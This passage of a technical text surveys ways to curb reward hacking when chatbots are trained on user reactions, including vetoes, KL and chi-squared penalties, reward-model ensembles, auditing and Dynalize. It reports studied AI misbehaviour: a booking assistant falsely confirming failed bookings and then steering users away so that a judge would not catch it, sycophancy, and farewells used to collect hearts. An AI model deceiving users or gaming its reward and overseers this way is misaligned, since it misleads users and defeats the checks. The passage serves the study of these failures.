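Above the threshold, extra helpfulness adds no reward. A reply with an H of 0.51 and a P[Love] of 0.05 scores higher than one with an H of 0.95 and a P[Love] of 0.04, so training pushes the policy toward replies that are just helpful enough and as charming as possible. A developer could reduce this problem by adding some reward for helpfulness above the threshold, but that would bring back a weight.

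The rule also depends on the helpfulness model scoring harmful replies below the threshold. If annotators liked flattering answers or missed confident mistakes, the model may score such replies above it, and the hearts reward will then favour them. Training would also push the language model towards replies whose helpfulness is overrated, as it does with any learned score. Because the rule is applied to each reply separately, it would miss habits that become tiresome only through repetition.

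### Vetoes that produced subtler manipulation

A veto removes bad conversations from the training data whatever rating the user gave. Williams and colleagues added one to their experiments with simulated users. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and flagged harmful ones. The team tried four versions:

| Judge | What it does | What happens to flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
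| General | Answers whether the chatbot's behaviour is harmful | Discarded |
| Constitution | Answers the same question using a list of written principles | Discarded |
| Five-point | Rates harm from 1 to 5 and flags anything above 2 | Discarded |
| Negative training | Answers the general question | Used as examples of what not to do |

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four was clearly the best. Combining the five-point scale with negative training did not give the advantages of both.

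Without a veto, the booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Adding a veto stopped this, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether the trip was a good idea. Users who decide to stay at home have no reason to suspect anything, whereas those given a false confirmation find out when they reach the airport.

The judge could see the failed booking, and its instructions explained that the user could not and that hiding an error is a form of deception. It still let many of the steering replies through. Users gave bad ratings to any mention of an error, and the veto removed the lies, so steering was one of the few ways left to earn a good rating.

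Even with a judge that rarely makes mistakes, most of the positive examples can be harmful. If half of all conversations are harmful, users rate the harmful ones highest, and the judge catches 95% of them, then harmful conversations make up only about 5% of those that remain. But if the developer uses the best-rated sixteenth of the remaining conversations as positive examples, about three quarters of these examples will be harmful.

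### How borderline examples teach harm

Williams and colleagues found that a model can also learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the judge rates as harmless, so missed cases do not explain all the results. In the therapy and political settings, the judges removed most of the openly harmful conversations, and those that remained were much less harmful than the model's typical output, but the trained models still behaved harmfully.

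A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose harm is scored from 0 to 10, the judge removes every reply above 4, and users give higher ratings to replies that encourage them more. The best-rated replies that remain are just below 4, so training makes replies like them more common. The next version's replies cluster around 4, and because they vary, about half are above it. Removing that half from the training data does not make such replies less likely. The best-rated remaining replies are again just below 4, so the policy stops changing, and about half of its replies to users are still above 4. This fits the team's observation that the judges vetoed a large share of conversations in most settings.

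The judge might pass borderline replies, such as one that sympathises with an urge to gamble and leaves out the risks. If training rewards thousands of these, the policy may also learn a general habit of taking the user's side and playing down the danger, including when someone proposes to steal.

Using vetoed conversations as negative examples should help, because it makes replies over the line less likely, but in the experiments this version did not clearly beat the others. A company could also set the line well below the level of harm it would accept, though this would discard more harmless conversations. It could also keep the judge running after release to block harmful replies before users see them. Dai and colleagues recommend checks before and after the model writes, in addition to training. Such a check would stop open encouragement to steal, but a judge that could not detect the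 booking assistant's steering during training would also miss it in live conversations.

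## Limiting how far the policy moves: KL penalties, early stopping and weaker uses of the predictor

Keeping the policy close to its starting point doesn't require a list of harms, unlike a constraint, which guards only against harms the developer has thought of. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reasoning: while the policy stays near the original model, the reward model scores replies like those it learned from, and developers know that the language of the replies is of reasonable quality.

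The method works well against replies the original model would almost never write, but it does little against a bad habit the original model already has in mild form, such as saying goodbye too soon.

### What a KL penalty charges for

The over-optimisation curves measure movement by the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference model π₀. This is the average, over the new policy's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under π₀. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If a policy stops writing replies that made up half of π₀'s total probability and doubles the probability of the rest, its divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

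Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is the price of divergence (unrelated to the β in the over-optimisation curves). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward usually arrives at the end of a reply, while the penalty applies token by token. If the policy writes "Bye" with probability 0.4 at a point where the reference model would have done so with probability 0.1, that token costs β · ln 4 ≈ 1.39β.

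The best policy under this penalty has a simple form. Let

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β · ln(π*/π₀) + β · ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

average of β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy affects only the second term, which is best when the divergence from π* is zero, so the optimum is π* itself. π* multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. This is the rule from the calculation of sycophancy, with k = 1/β. A reply with zero probability under the reference model would stay impossible, but language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability. The penalty therefore discourages strange replies but doesn't rule them out.

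### The price of a goodbye

In Meta's heart experiment, 0.72% of replies contained "bye" in the baseline and 2.8% in the aggressive version, so the odds of a farewell rose by a factor of 3.97. Suppose, as an illustration, that the baseline is the reference model and that every farewell earns a fixed amount more reward than any other reply. An advantage of 1.38β is then enough to explain the increase, because e^1.38 ≈ 3.97. If the developer halved β, the same advantage would multiply the odds by about 16, and farewells would make up about 10% of replies. At a quarter of the original β, they would make up 64%.

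The extra farewells add very little divergence:

0.028 · ln(0.028/0.0072) + 0.972 · ln(0.972/0.9928) ≈ 0.017 nats.

The divergence is an average over all replies, and about 97% of them still contain no farewell. Concentrating the farewells on fewer prompts would not change the average by much. If they all came in response to 5% of prompts, where their rate rose from 14.4% to 56%, the average divergence would be 0.023 nats. A policy allowed to move by one nat could make this change and have about 98% of its allowance left.

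A higher β would reduce the number of farewells, but it would also hold back every improvement that earns the same reward, because the penalty depends only on probabilities and not on whether a change is a hack or an improvement. Doubling β in this example would bring farewells down from 2.8% to 1.4%. It would also halve the frequency of a better answer that had the same reward advantage and was equally rare to begin with.

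Meta's results also show that the formula predicts an actual training run poorly. With β fixed, tripling the weight on hearts should triple the farewell's advantage and so cube the factor by which its odds rise. The moderate version multiplied the odds by 2.8, so the aggressive version, with three times the weight, should have said goodbye in about 14% of replies, but it did so in only 2.8%. The formula describes where training would end if it continued until no further gain was possible, whereas Meta stopped after about 10,000 steps. Meta's algorithm also trained on the highest-scoring of four replies, regardless of how large its lead was.

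### Stopping early

Stopping training early also limits how far the policy moves. In experiments on over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected true quality much as early stopping did. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but did not improve quality at a given distance from that point. They cautioned that this finding might be sensitive to the training settings.

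It is hard to know when to stop training, because the proxy score keeps rising after quality has peaked, so developers need another way to measure quality. Nie and colleagues save copies of the model during training and evaluate them the same way as the finished candidates, so they can deploy an earlier copy if it does better.

Early stopping also protects less against hacks that a policy learns quickly. Meta's moderate version already showed most of the aggressive version's increase in farewells, but only about a third of its increase in hearts. Stopping a run halfway may therefore sacrifice much of the benefit while leaving much of the hack in place.

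Some limit is still much better than none. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing such methods. Training without a penalty usually improved the starting model only modestly. With a well-chosen KL penalty, the score rose from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 20.6% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 26.3% to 52.8% for the largest.

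### How far best-of-N can move a policy

Best-of-N sampling has a built-in limit. It selects from N replies drawn from the policy, so it can make any reply at most N times as probable as it was under the policy.

The bound on the KL divergence follows from the same idea. Rank all possible replies by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A reply at rank u wins only if the other N − 1 draws rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by N · u^(N−1). Among the winners, the average of ln u is −1/N. The average logarithm of the multiple is therefore

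ln N − (N − 1)/N,

the formula that Gao and colleagues used.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence. Researchers had long treated it as exact. If a model can give just two replies, each with probability one half, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as N increases. The expression is close to exact when the N draws are unlikely to include the same reply twice, as with most long answers.

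Repeated rounds move the policy further. Suppose the policy learns to imitate its best-of-four replies perfectly, and the developer then selects the best of four again with the same predictor. The new winner is the best of four earlier winners, or the best of 16 original replies. The last column of the table shows what would happen to farewells if they beat every other reply.

| Rounds of best-of-four | Equivalent N | Bound on KL (nats) | Share of farewells |
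|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.72% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 11% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 37% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 84% |

Each further round adds more than the first, approaching ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats per round. The 2.8% after one round matches Meta's aggressive version by coincidence, since Meta's training was not a single perfect round. Han and colleagues repeated the selection throughout training, so their total movement could exceed 0.64 nats. They also used a KL penalty, but they have not published how far the final policies moved.

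### When extreme scores are cheap

The KL penalty is also weak against very rare replies with enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference model.

Suppose, for example, that the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. A score above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion replies. A policy that produces such scores 1% of the time raises its average by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Scores above 100,000 occur once in 10¹⁵ replies. Producing these once in 10,000 replies also raises the average by at least about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats. The divergence is smaller because higher scores let the policy produce extreme replies less often for the same gain, while the greater rarity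 of those replies adds to the divergence only logarithmically.

If true value is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the reference model is worth almost exactly as much to users as that model, whatever its score. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They also think that fixing the divergence at a set level would probably not prevent it, because training could push the policy toward ever more extreme scores and sacrifice real quality to keep the divergence at that level.

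The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, because it cannot reinforce a one-in-a-billion reply until the policy has produced it. Zhang and colleagues' work on heavy tails also shows that best-of-N sampling avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad family of distributions.

Real reward models do not seem to meet the theorem's main condition, since the two that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens also found no exploit that worked at a small KL divergence. The best string was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would have produced a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. A predictor of hearts is safe from this problem if its reward is a probability, but not if the developer uses the raw number from which the probability is computed, which has no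 upper limit.

The reassuring result for light-tailed, independent errors also holds when training uses a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues saw quality fall because real errors are not independent of value.

Even a predictor that is right on average at every level of quality can fail. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, value has a standard deviation of 1. The predictor scores replies perfectly if their value is more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. As a developer raises the required score, more and more of the replies that pass are mediocre ones whose scores were inflated by noise, and the average value of passing replies falls back to that of an ordinary reply. A reaction predictor could have this flaw if it scored excellent and terrible answers accurately but the ones in between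 unreliably.

### The chi-squared alternative

Where the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) − 1, over the new policy's replies.

A reply that has become a million times as probable contributes about 14 to the first average and a million to the second. The table compares the two averages for the farewells and for the extreme scores above. Their scales differ, so values can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

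| Change in the policy | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Farewells rise from 0.72% to 2.8% | 0.017 | 0.06 |
| Farewells rise from 0.72% to 100% | 4.9 | 138 |
| One-in-a-billion replies rise to 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| One-in-10¹⁵ replies rise to 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10,000,000 |

The more extreme trick incurs a smaller penalty than the other under KL, but one a hundred times as large under chi-squared. The extra farewells have the smallest chi-squared penalty in the table because the model already said goodbye often enough that a fourfold increase is a small change.

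Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a theoretical reason to prefer chi-squared. They call a policy reward hacking if it was optimised for a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour, but ends up with a lower true reward than the reference model. If r is that correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference model, they prove that

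true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has really improved. With r = 0.5 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, improvement is guaranteed if χ² is below 1.33. A weaker correlation requires a lower limit on χ².

Meta could not use P[Love]'s correlation of 0.95 as r in this formula, because it was calculated from the average scores of ten models and r is calculated from individual replies. The 0.95 also measures agreement with live hearts rather than with the true reward, which is whatever serves users.

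In their test on language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model to measure the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented a collapse, and the difference of 0.13 between them is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.27 across the five KL runs. The team chose the best strength for each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a company cannot do. Chi-squared also seemed to work well over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more than its higher best result to a company that has to guess the strength.

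Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing how often each policy reaches each situation, which matters for whole conversations. The usual penalty compares the policies' choices at each step, but small changes in those choices can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave almost the same doses as the reference policy took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot trained on single replies, but they differ over several turns. For example, if 2.8% of replies contain a farewell and these are spread at random, about 25% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one, compared with 7% at the baseline rate.

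Zhang and colleagues tested a closely related family, the Rényi divergences, one of which equals ln(1 + χ²). They raised the proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, which preserved the order of the replies but made the extreme scores enormous. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalties.

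This confirms the theory in the conditions it describes, but Zhang and colleagues created those conditions deliberately and note that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also used the same β for every penalty. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so it penalized the same policy movement at least as heavily. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

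Other researchers have changed the reward model and the penalty together. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that its combination did better than a standard reward model with a KL penalty on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, as judged by GPT-4. None of these studies used reactions from real users.

### Meta's ceiling on the win rate

After version 12 of their character model scored well on the reward model but failed with users, Nie and colleagues set limits on how much better a new version may look. They measure its reward-model win rate against the previous version on both internal and user traffic, and treat a large gap between the two rates as a sign of overfitting. They also treat an unusually high win rate as a warning, and want it below 65%, ideally at 60%. Elsewhere in the paper they give the ceiling as 70%, which version 12 exceeded by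 less than a point.

The team also measures win rates with a second kind of preference model, which reads both replies together and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning uses only the kind that scores each reply separately, so the second kind is a partly independent check.

Best-of-N sampling helps show how strict the 65% ceiling on win rate is. The highest-scoring of N + 1 random replies is equally likely to be any of them, so the best of N replies beats one more reply with probability N/(N + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot exceed this. Choosing the better of two replies gives a win rate of at most 67%, at a divergence of at most 0.19 nats. The ceiling therefore allows a new version slightly less measured improvement than the old version could get by writing two replies to every prompt and keeping the one the reward model scores higher. The new version may still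 have moved much further than 0.19 nats, since training can change much that the reward model does not score.

A ceiling on the win rate would also miss a rare hack. If farewells rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies and beat every other reply, they add only about one percentage point to the win rate. The exact figures of 65% and 60% are also weakly supported, because they come from eight launches, of which one clearly failed.

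Each comparison is with the previous version, so the ceiling limits the size of each step but not the total distance. The KL penalty in Nie and colleagues' reinforcement learning works similarly. Its reference model is a moving average of earlier checkpoints that follows the policy during training, so a policy that moves slowly enough can end up far from where it began.

Updating the reference model has advantages, because a fixed one would eventually hold back real improvements. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared resetting the reference model during training with gradient regularisation, the alternative to the KL penalty that it proposes. Resets did slightly better with the strongest reward model, where hacking was less common. This fits Meta's practice of collecting new annotations and running an A/B test after each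 version. If nobody updates the predictor, a moving reference model would mostly let the policy drift towards the predictor's errors.

### Ranking candidates, rewarding replies or checking releases

Nie and colleagues also reduced the role of the reaction predictors. They call these predictors auxiliary rewards when describing the method, but explain in the results section that they do not optimise them directly in reinforcement learning, because of the four biases they had found and the failure of version 12. They use only the predictors of continued conversation and thumbs-up, as extra scores for ranking the candidate replies that the policy imitates before reinforcement learning begins.

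Ranking candidate replies is a weaker use of the predictor because the candidates come from existing models. With k candidates, a reply can become at most k times as common among the training examples as it was in the output of the model that wrote it. The policy also cannot adjust to the predictor thousands of times in a row, as it can in reinforcement learning. The predictor's biases still affect the ranking, so a predictor that overrates long answers will rank them too high. This effect can build up if the next version learns from the last one's replies.

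Han and colleagues, at the same company, trained directly on hearts. Their algorithm also ranked candidates, since it picked the best of four replies and trained the policy to imitate it. The two approaches differ mainly in how often they use the predictor and what they combine it with. Han and colleagues used P[Love] throughout training to choose among replies to everyday prompts, and the policy generated new candidates as it changed. Nie and colleagues built one set of ranked examples for each version and combined the predictors with a preference model. A company that adopted "ranking only" but repeated it every few minutes would be close to training on the predictor directly.

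The evidence for the two choices differs in kind. Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, so the increases in hearts and farewells can be attributed to the weight on P[Love]. Farewells increased even though the researchers used a KL penalty throughout. Nie and colleagues have not published an A/B test of the predictors' contribution, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether ranking with them improved the product. Version 12, which was trained against a preference model, is also weak support for their caution. The four biases are a better argument for it, and the farewells in Han and colleagues' experiment are an example of one of them.

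On this evidence, the cautious choice looks better for most products. Direct training on hearts clearly increased them only at the weight that also caused visible hacking, and Meta wanted hearts only as a sign of satisfaction. The case for direct training is stronger where the model can't easily get the reaction without doing the job, as when users keep the code it writes.

The weakest use of a predictor is to check finished models, as Han and colleagues also propose. P[Love]'s record supports this use only for models not trained on P[Love]. A company that wants a predictor for both training and checking could train a second one on separate data and use it only for checking, although two predictors that learn from the same kind of reactions will probably share many errors.

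## Repairing the reward while training goes on

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward's faults but doesn't fix them. A company can also correct the reward. Cleaner data or additional reward models can help when the predictor misjudges how users will react. If users really do reward flattery, the company has to penalize it or find a different signal.

### Cleaning the training data

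Han and colleagues used a lightweight safety classifier to filter the heart data, but this barely reduced P[Love]'s bias against proper refusals. They then left the data largely unfiltered, partly because heavier filtering could have introduced unexpected biases.

The filter may have failed because the low scores correctly predicted how users react to refusals. Deleting examples also gives the predictor no examples of refusals that deserve a high score. Peng and colleagues had more success with WildReward, where they corrected the labels of justified refusals.

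New data can work well when the fault is easy to define. Meta's character model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and its reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. Nie and colleagues collected extra preference pairs to correct the bias, and also trained the policy on examples built from live failures. On a hard test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. They made both changes at once, so the new pairs may account for only part of the drop.

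To find faults that nobody has reported yet, the same team counts stylistic features, such as length, formatting, emoji or a phrase like "I feel like". It compares how common each feature is in the replies annotators chose and in those they rejected. If 40% of the chosen replies contained emoji and only 25% of the rejected ones did, a reward model could learn to treat emoji as a sign of quality. The team also compares the candidate replies it keeps for training with those it discards, and repeats the counts after each stage of training. It drops pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emoji.

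These counts cannot show whether a feature is a fault, since replies with more emoji may also be better. They also cover only the features someone has thought of. Still, the method would suit heart data and could have flagged the link between "bye" and hearts before training.

Hiding a feature from the reward model does not always stop its spread. When Nie and colleagues hid emoji, the policy still used more of them, and the researchers attributed this to imitation of earlier turns. But the policy trains on fixed conversation histories, so it has no more emoji to copy at the end than at the start, and imitation alone would explain a steady level better than an increase. Training may have strengthened the copying, perhaps because the reward model gave higher scores to replies that matched the mood of the conversation. If the team also removed emoji from the histories and the count still rose,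 the reward would probably be the cause.

### Why several reward models share one blind spot

A reply that exploits one reward model's mistake may not fool another. An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same reply, and a developer can combine their scores by taking

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, so that disagreement lowers the reward.

Suppose five models score one reply 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another reply 1.5. The first reply has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.5 against 1. The second also ranks higher under the variance penalty if λ is 0.5, because the first reply's variance of 4 reduces its score from 2 to 0.

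Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 replies, using the lowest of the five scores or penalising variance among them prevented over-optimisation, while using the mean failed when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

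The noise in that experiment was random, and ensembles are good at removing random errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made some of the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final training.

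If each model's error has variance v, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the error in the mean of k models has variance

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

In the earlier best-of-four example, value and error varied equally, so half of the winner's lead in score was real. Averaging five models with independent errors would raise the real share to 83%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models would raise it to 63%, and adding more models could never raise it above 67%.

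*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models reduce hacking, but warns that models built from the same base tend to share errors, which averaging cannot remove. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) says that when judges are correlated, the information they provide grows more slowly than their number. Using different model families may not be enough to prevent hacking either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers, one of them the policy itself. The policy still learned to hack the reward, apparently with tricks that worked on all four models.

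Five predictors trained on the same heart reactions would all learn that farewells attract hearts. They would give a needless goodbye similarly high scores, so neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing variance would lower its reward.

### Auditing the reward model and discounting doubtful scores

A reward model may give the same score to a good reply and to one that exploits its flaws, yet process the two differently. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this difference to tell them apart. They train a "Hacker", a language model that searches for replies the reward model overrates, and an "Auditor", a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor estimates the probability A that a reply is genuinely good. Training rewards the Hacker for high scores and penalizes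 it when the Auditor detects an exploit, while the Auditor continues to train on the Hacker's new exploits.

The team then freezes the Auditor and trains an ordinary policy on the reward

r(x, y) · A^γ,

where γ sets how severely to punish suspicion. On a test set of high-scoring replies, A averaged 0.89 for genuine replies and 0.21 for exploits. At γ = 2, a reply with the first value keeps 79% of its reward and one with the second keeps 4%. The formula needs positive scores, because shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it.

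The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| One reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| Ensemble, using the mean | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

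The Auditor removed most of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. However, it learned to recognize genuine replies from the ones annotators preferred, which the team had first checked against measures of the right answer. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures that come from the preference data itself. If heart reactions replaced annotators' choices, warm farewells would count as genuine, and there is no measure of the right answer that would remove them.

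Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a cheaper method that needs no second model. A scoring error that puts a reply on the wrong side of its group's average reverses the update. They calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move a reply across:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Here A is the reply's score minus the group average (not the Auditor's probability), h is the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score, and h̄ is the group's average list. The method multiplies each reply's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. A reply with Δ = 4ε keeps 75% of its effect, and a reply with Δ below ε has its effect reversed.

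The method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model against human-written summaries of posts from 21% to 60%, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble of three smaller reward models reached only 6%. With a different model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method did no better than standard training, and another approach beat both. It also failed to prevent a collapse when the KL penalty was very weak, and its advantage shrank as the reward model received more data. Its main limitation is that it discounts only scores that a small change could reverse, so it will not correct a predictor that has firmly learned to favour farewells.

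### How Dynalize writes penalties during training

An Auditor can lower the reward for a suspicious reply without showing the developer what is wrong with it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, a system that describes each fault in words.

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the replies that score above average for their prompt, because training will reinforce those. It can add one penalty at a time, in the form of a short description such as "asks two or more distinct questions in a single turn". The flaw has to appear in replies to at least two prompts, and a second check rejects penalties that repeat an existing one. A smaller model, the judge, then checks every training reply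 against the current list. The reward is

r(x, y) = reward model's score − λ · number of penalties the reply triggers,

with λ = 0.5 in the experiments. A reply that scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties gets 0.4, so it loses to a plainer reply that scores 0.9. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it. New penalties are written in the background, so training does not have to wait.

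The team tested Dynalize by training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In the first, Qwen wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The MindEval benchmark then graded Qwen's conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. In the second, Qwen wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories. A creative-writing benchmark graded these from 0 to 100.

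| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell, the usual sign of over-optimisation. Dynalize reached higher benchmark scores and lost less of the gain by the end of training. It still finished below its best on both tasks, so the penalties reduced the decline but did not stop it.

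The same language model wrote the penalties, played the patients and graded the counselling, which could have biased the result. Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same conversations, and Dynalize also scored higher with both. About half of its lead late in training came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers repeated phrases and formulaic replies, the same habits that many of the penalties targeted. The lead in clinical accuracy was smaller, at 0.19 points.

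Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew similarly until a penalty for such openings was added to the list. By the end of training, almost every story from the model trained without penalties contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In the story task, the share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

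One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so a judge who reads replies one at a time has no reason to object. Dynalize can catch such faults because the model that writes the penalties is given many replies together. But it can miss rarer habits for a while. If 2.8% of replies contained a farewell, as in Meta's aggressive version, a sample of this size would include farewells in replies to at least two prompts only about one time in five.

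Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each matching a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties with another that triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original, and a policy trained on it went through the same rise and decline.

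They describe the faults in this second run as mostly different from those in the first. One new fault was curt sign-offs such as "Night.", perhaps because so many of the earlier penalties had targeted wordiness. But some old faults also returned, such as asking several questions at once. Letting the policy converse with a simulated patient over several turns did not prevent hacking either.

Both reward models came from annotators' preferences, so nobody has shown that Dynalize works on user reactions. It is attractive there because it can penalize a flaw that users like. But a developer would have to choose λ again. P[Love] scores averaged about 0.02, so a penalty of 0.5 would outweigh almost any difference in predicted hearts and act as a veto. A much smaller penalty might not offset the reward from a popular flaw. Dynalize also depends on a language model detecting the flaw, and the veto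 models in the simulated-user experiments missed subtle steering.

### Retraining on fresh reactions

The repaired counselling model used no new human judgements. The system chose the preferred replies partly by their scores from the old reward model, so some of that model's mistakes could carry over. Retraining may work better when people judge what the latest policy writes.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of reward-model training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a large reward model stood in for people and labelled the newest policy's replies, and the team trained a new proxy reward model on those labels. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, but the gains slowed after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the data from every round worked much better than using only the latest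 data.

Policies trained from an earlier round's policy often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Starting again from the original model was safer but left less room for improvement. A company that keeps updating one model therefore has good reason to save versions from before a hack appeared.

A short training cycle keeps the data relevant. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor's five-hour cycle lets them train on reactions to the current model, or one very close to it, and that older data would make over-optimisation more likely. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. In an A/B test, training on the newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth.

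New reactions can correct a predictor that overrates what the policy has recently learned to write. But if people leave hearts for flattery, each new batch of reactions will reinforce the predictor's high scores for it.

### Satisfaction after the conversation

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not define that measure. Han and colleagues likewise suggest training on retention (whether users come back) or on trust.

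They also warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model than hearts. A user gives a heart to one reply, but a user who returns next week may have read 50 replies by then, and may return only because an exam is coming up. A single change therefore has a tiny effect on whether users return. If an improvement raised the share of new users who return from 20% to 20.1%, an A/B test would need about 2.5 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

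The signal also arrives late, because Han and colleagues' measure of retention takes up to 14 days. In that time, a company that released a version every five hours could replace its model more than 60 times, so the result would apply to a model no longer in use.

Training a model for retention can also teach it to make users dependent. Someone who gets a good answer about a dispute with a landlord may have no reason to return, while someone who has begun to check every text message with the chatbot will return the next day. People in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment were also more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so retention could be biased towards sycophancy, as thumbs-up ratings are.

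Asking users a month later whether the advice worked would measure satisfaction better, because more of them would have had time to find out. Low ratings from Claude users who seemed to regret following its advice suggest that ratings can reflect bad consequences once people have seen them. Few users would answer, so the survey would be more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for rewarding single replies.

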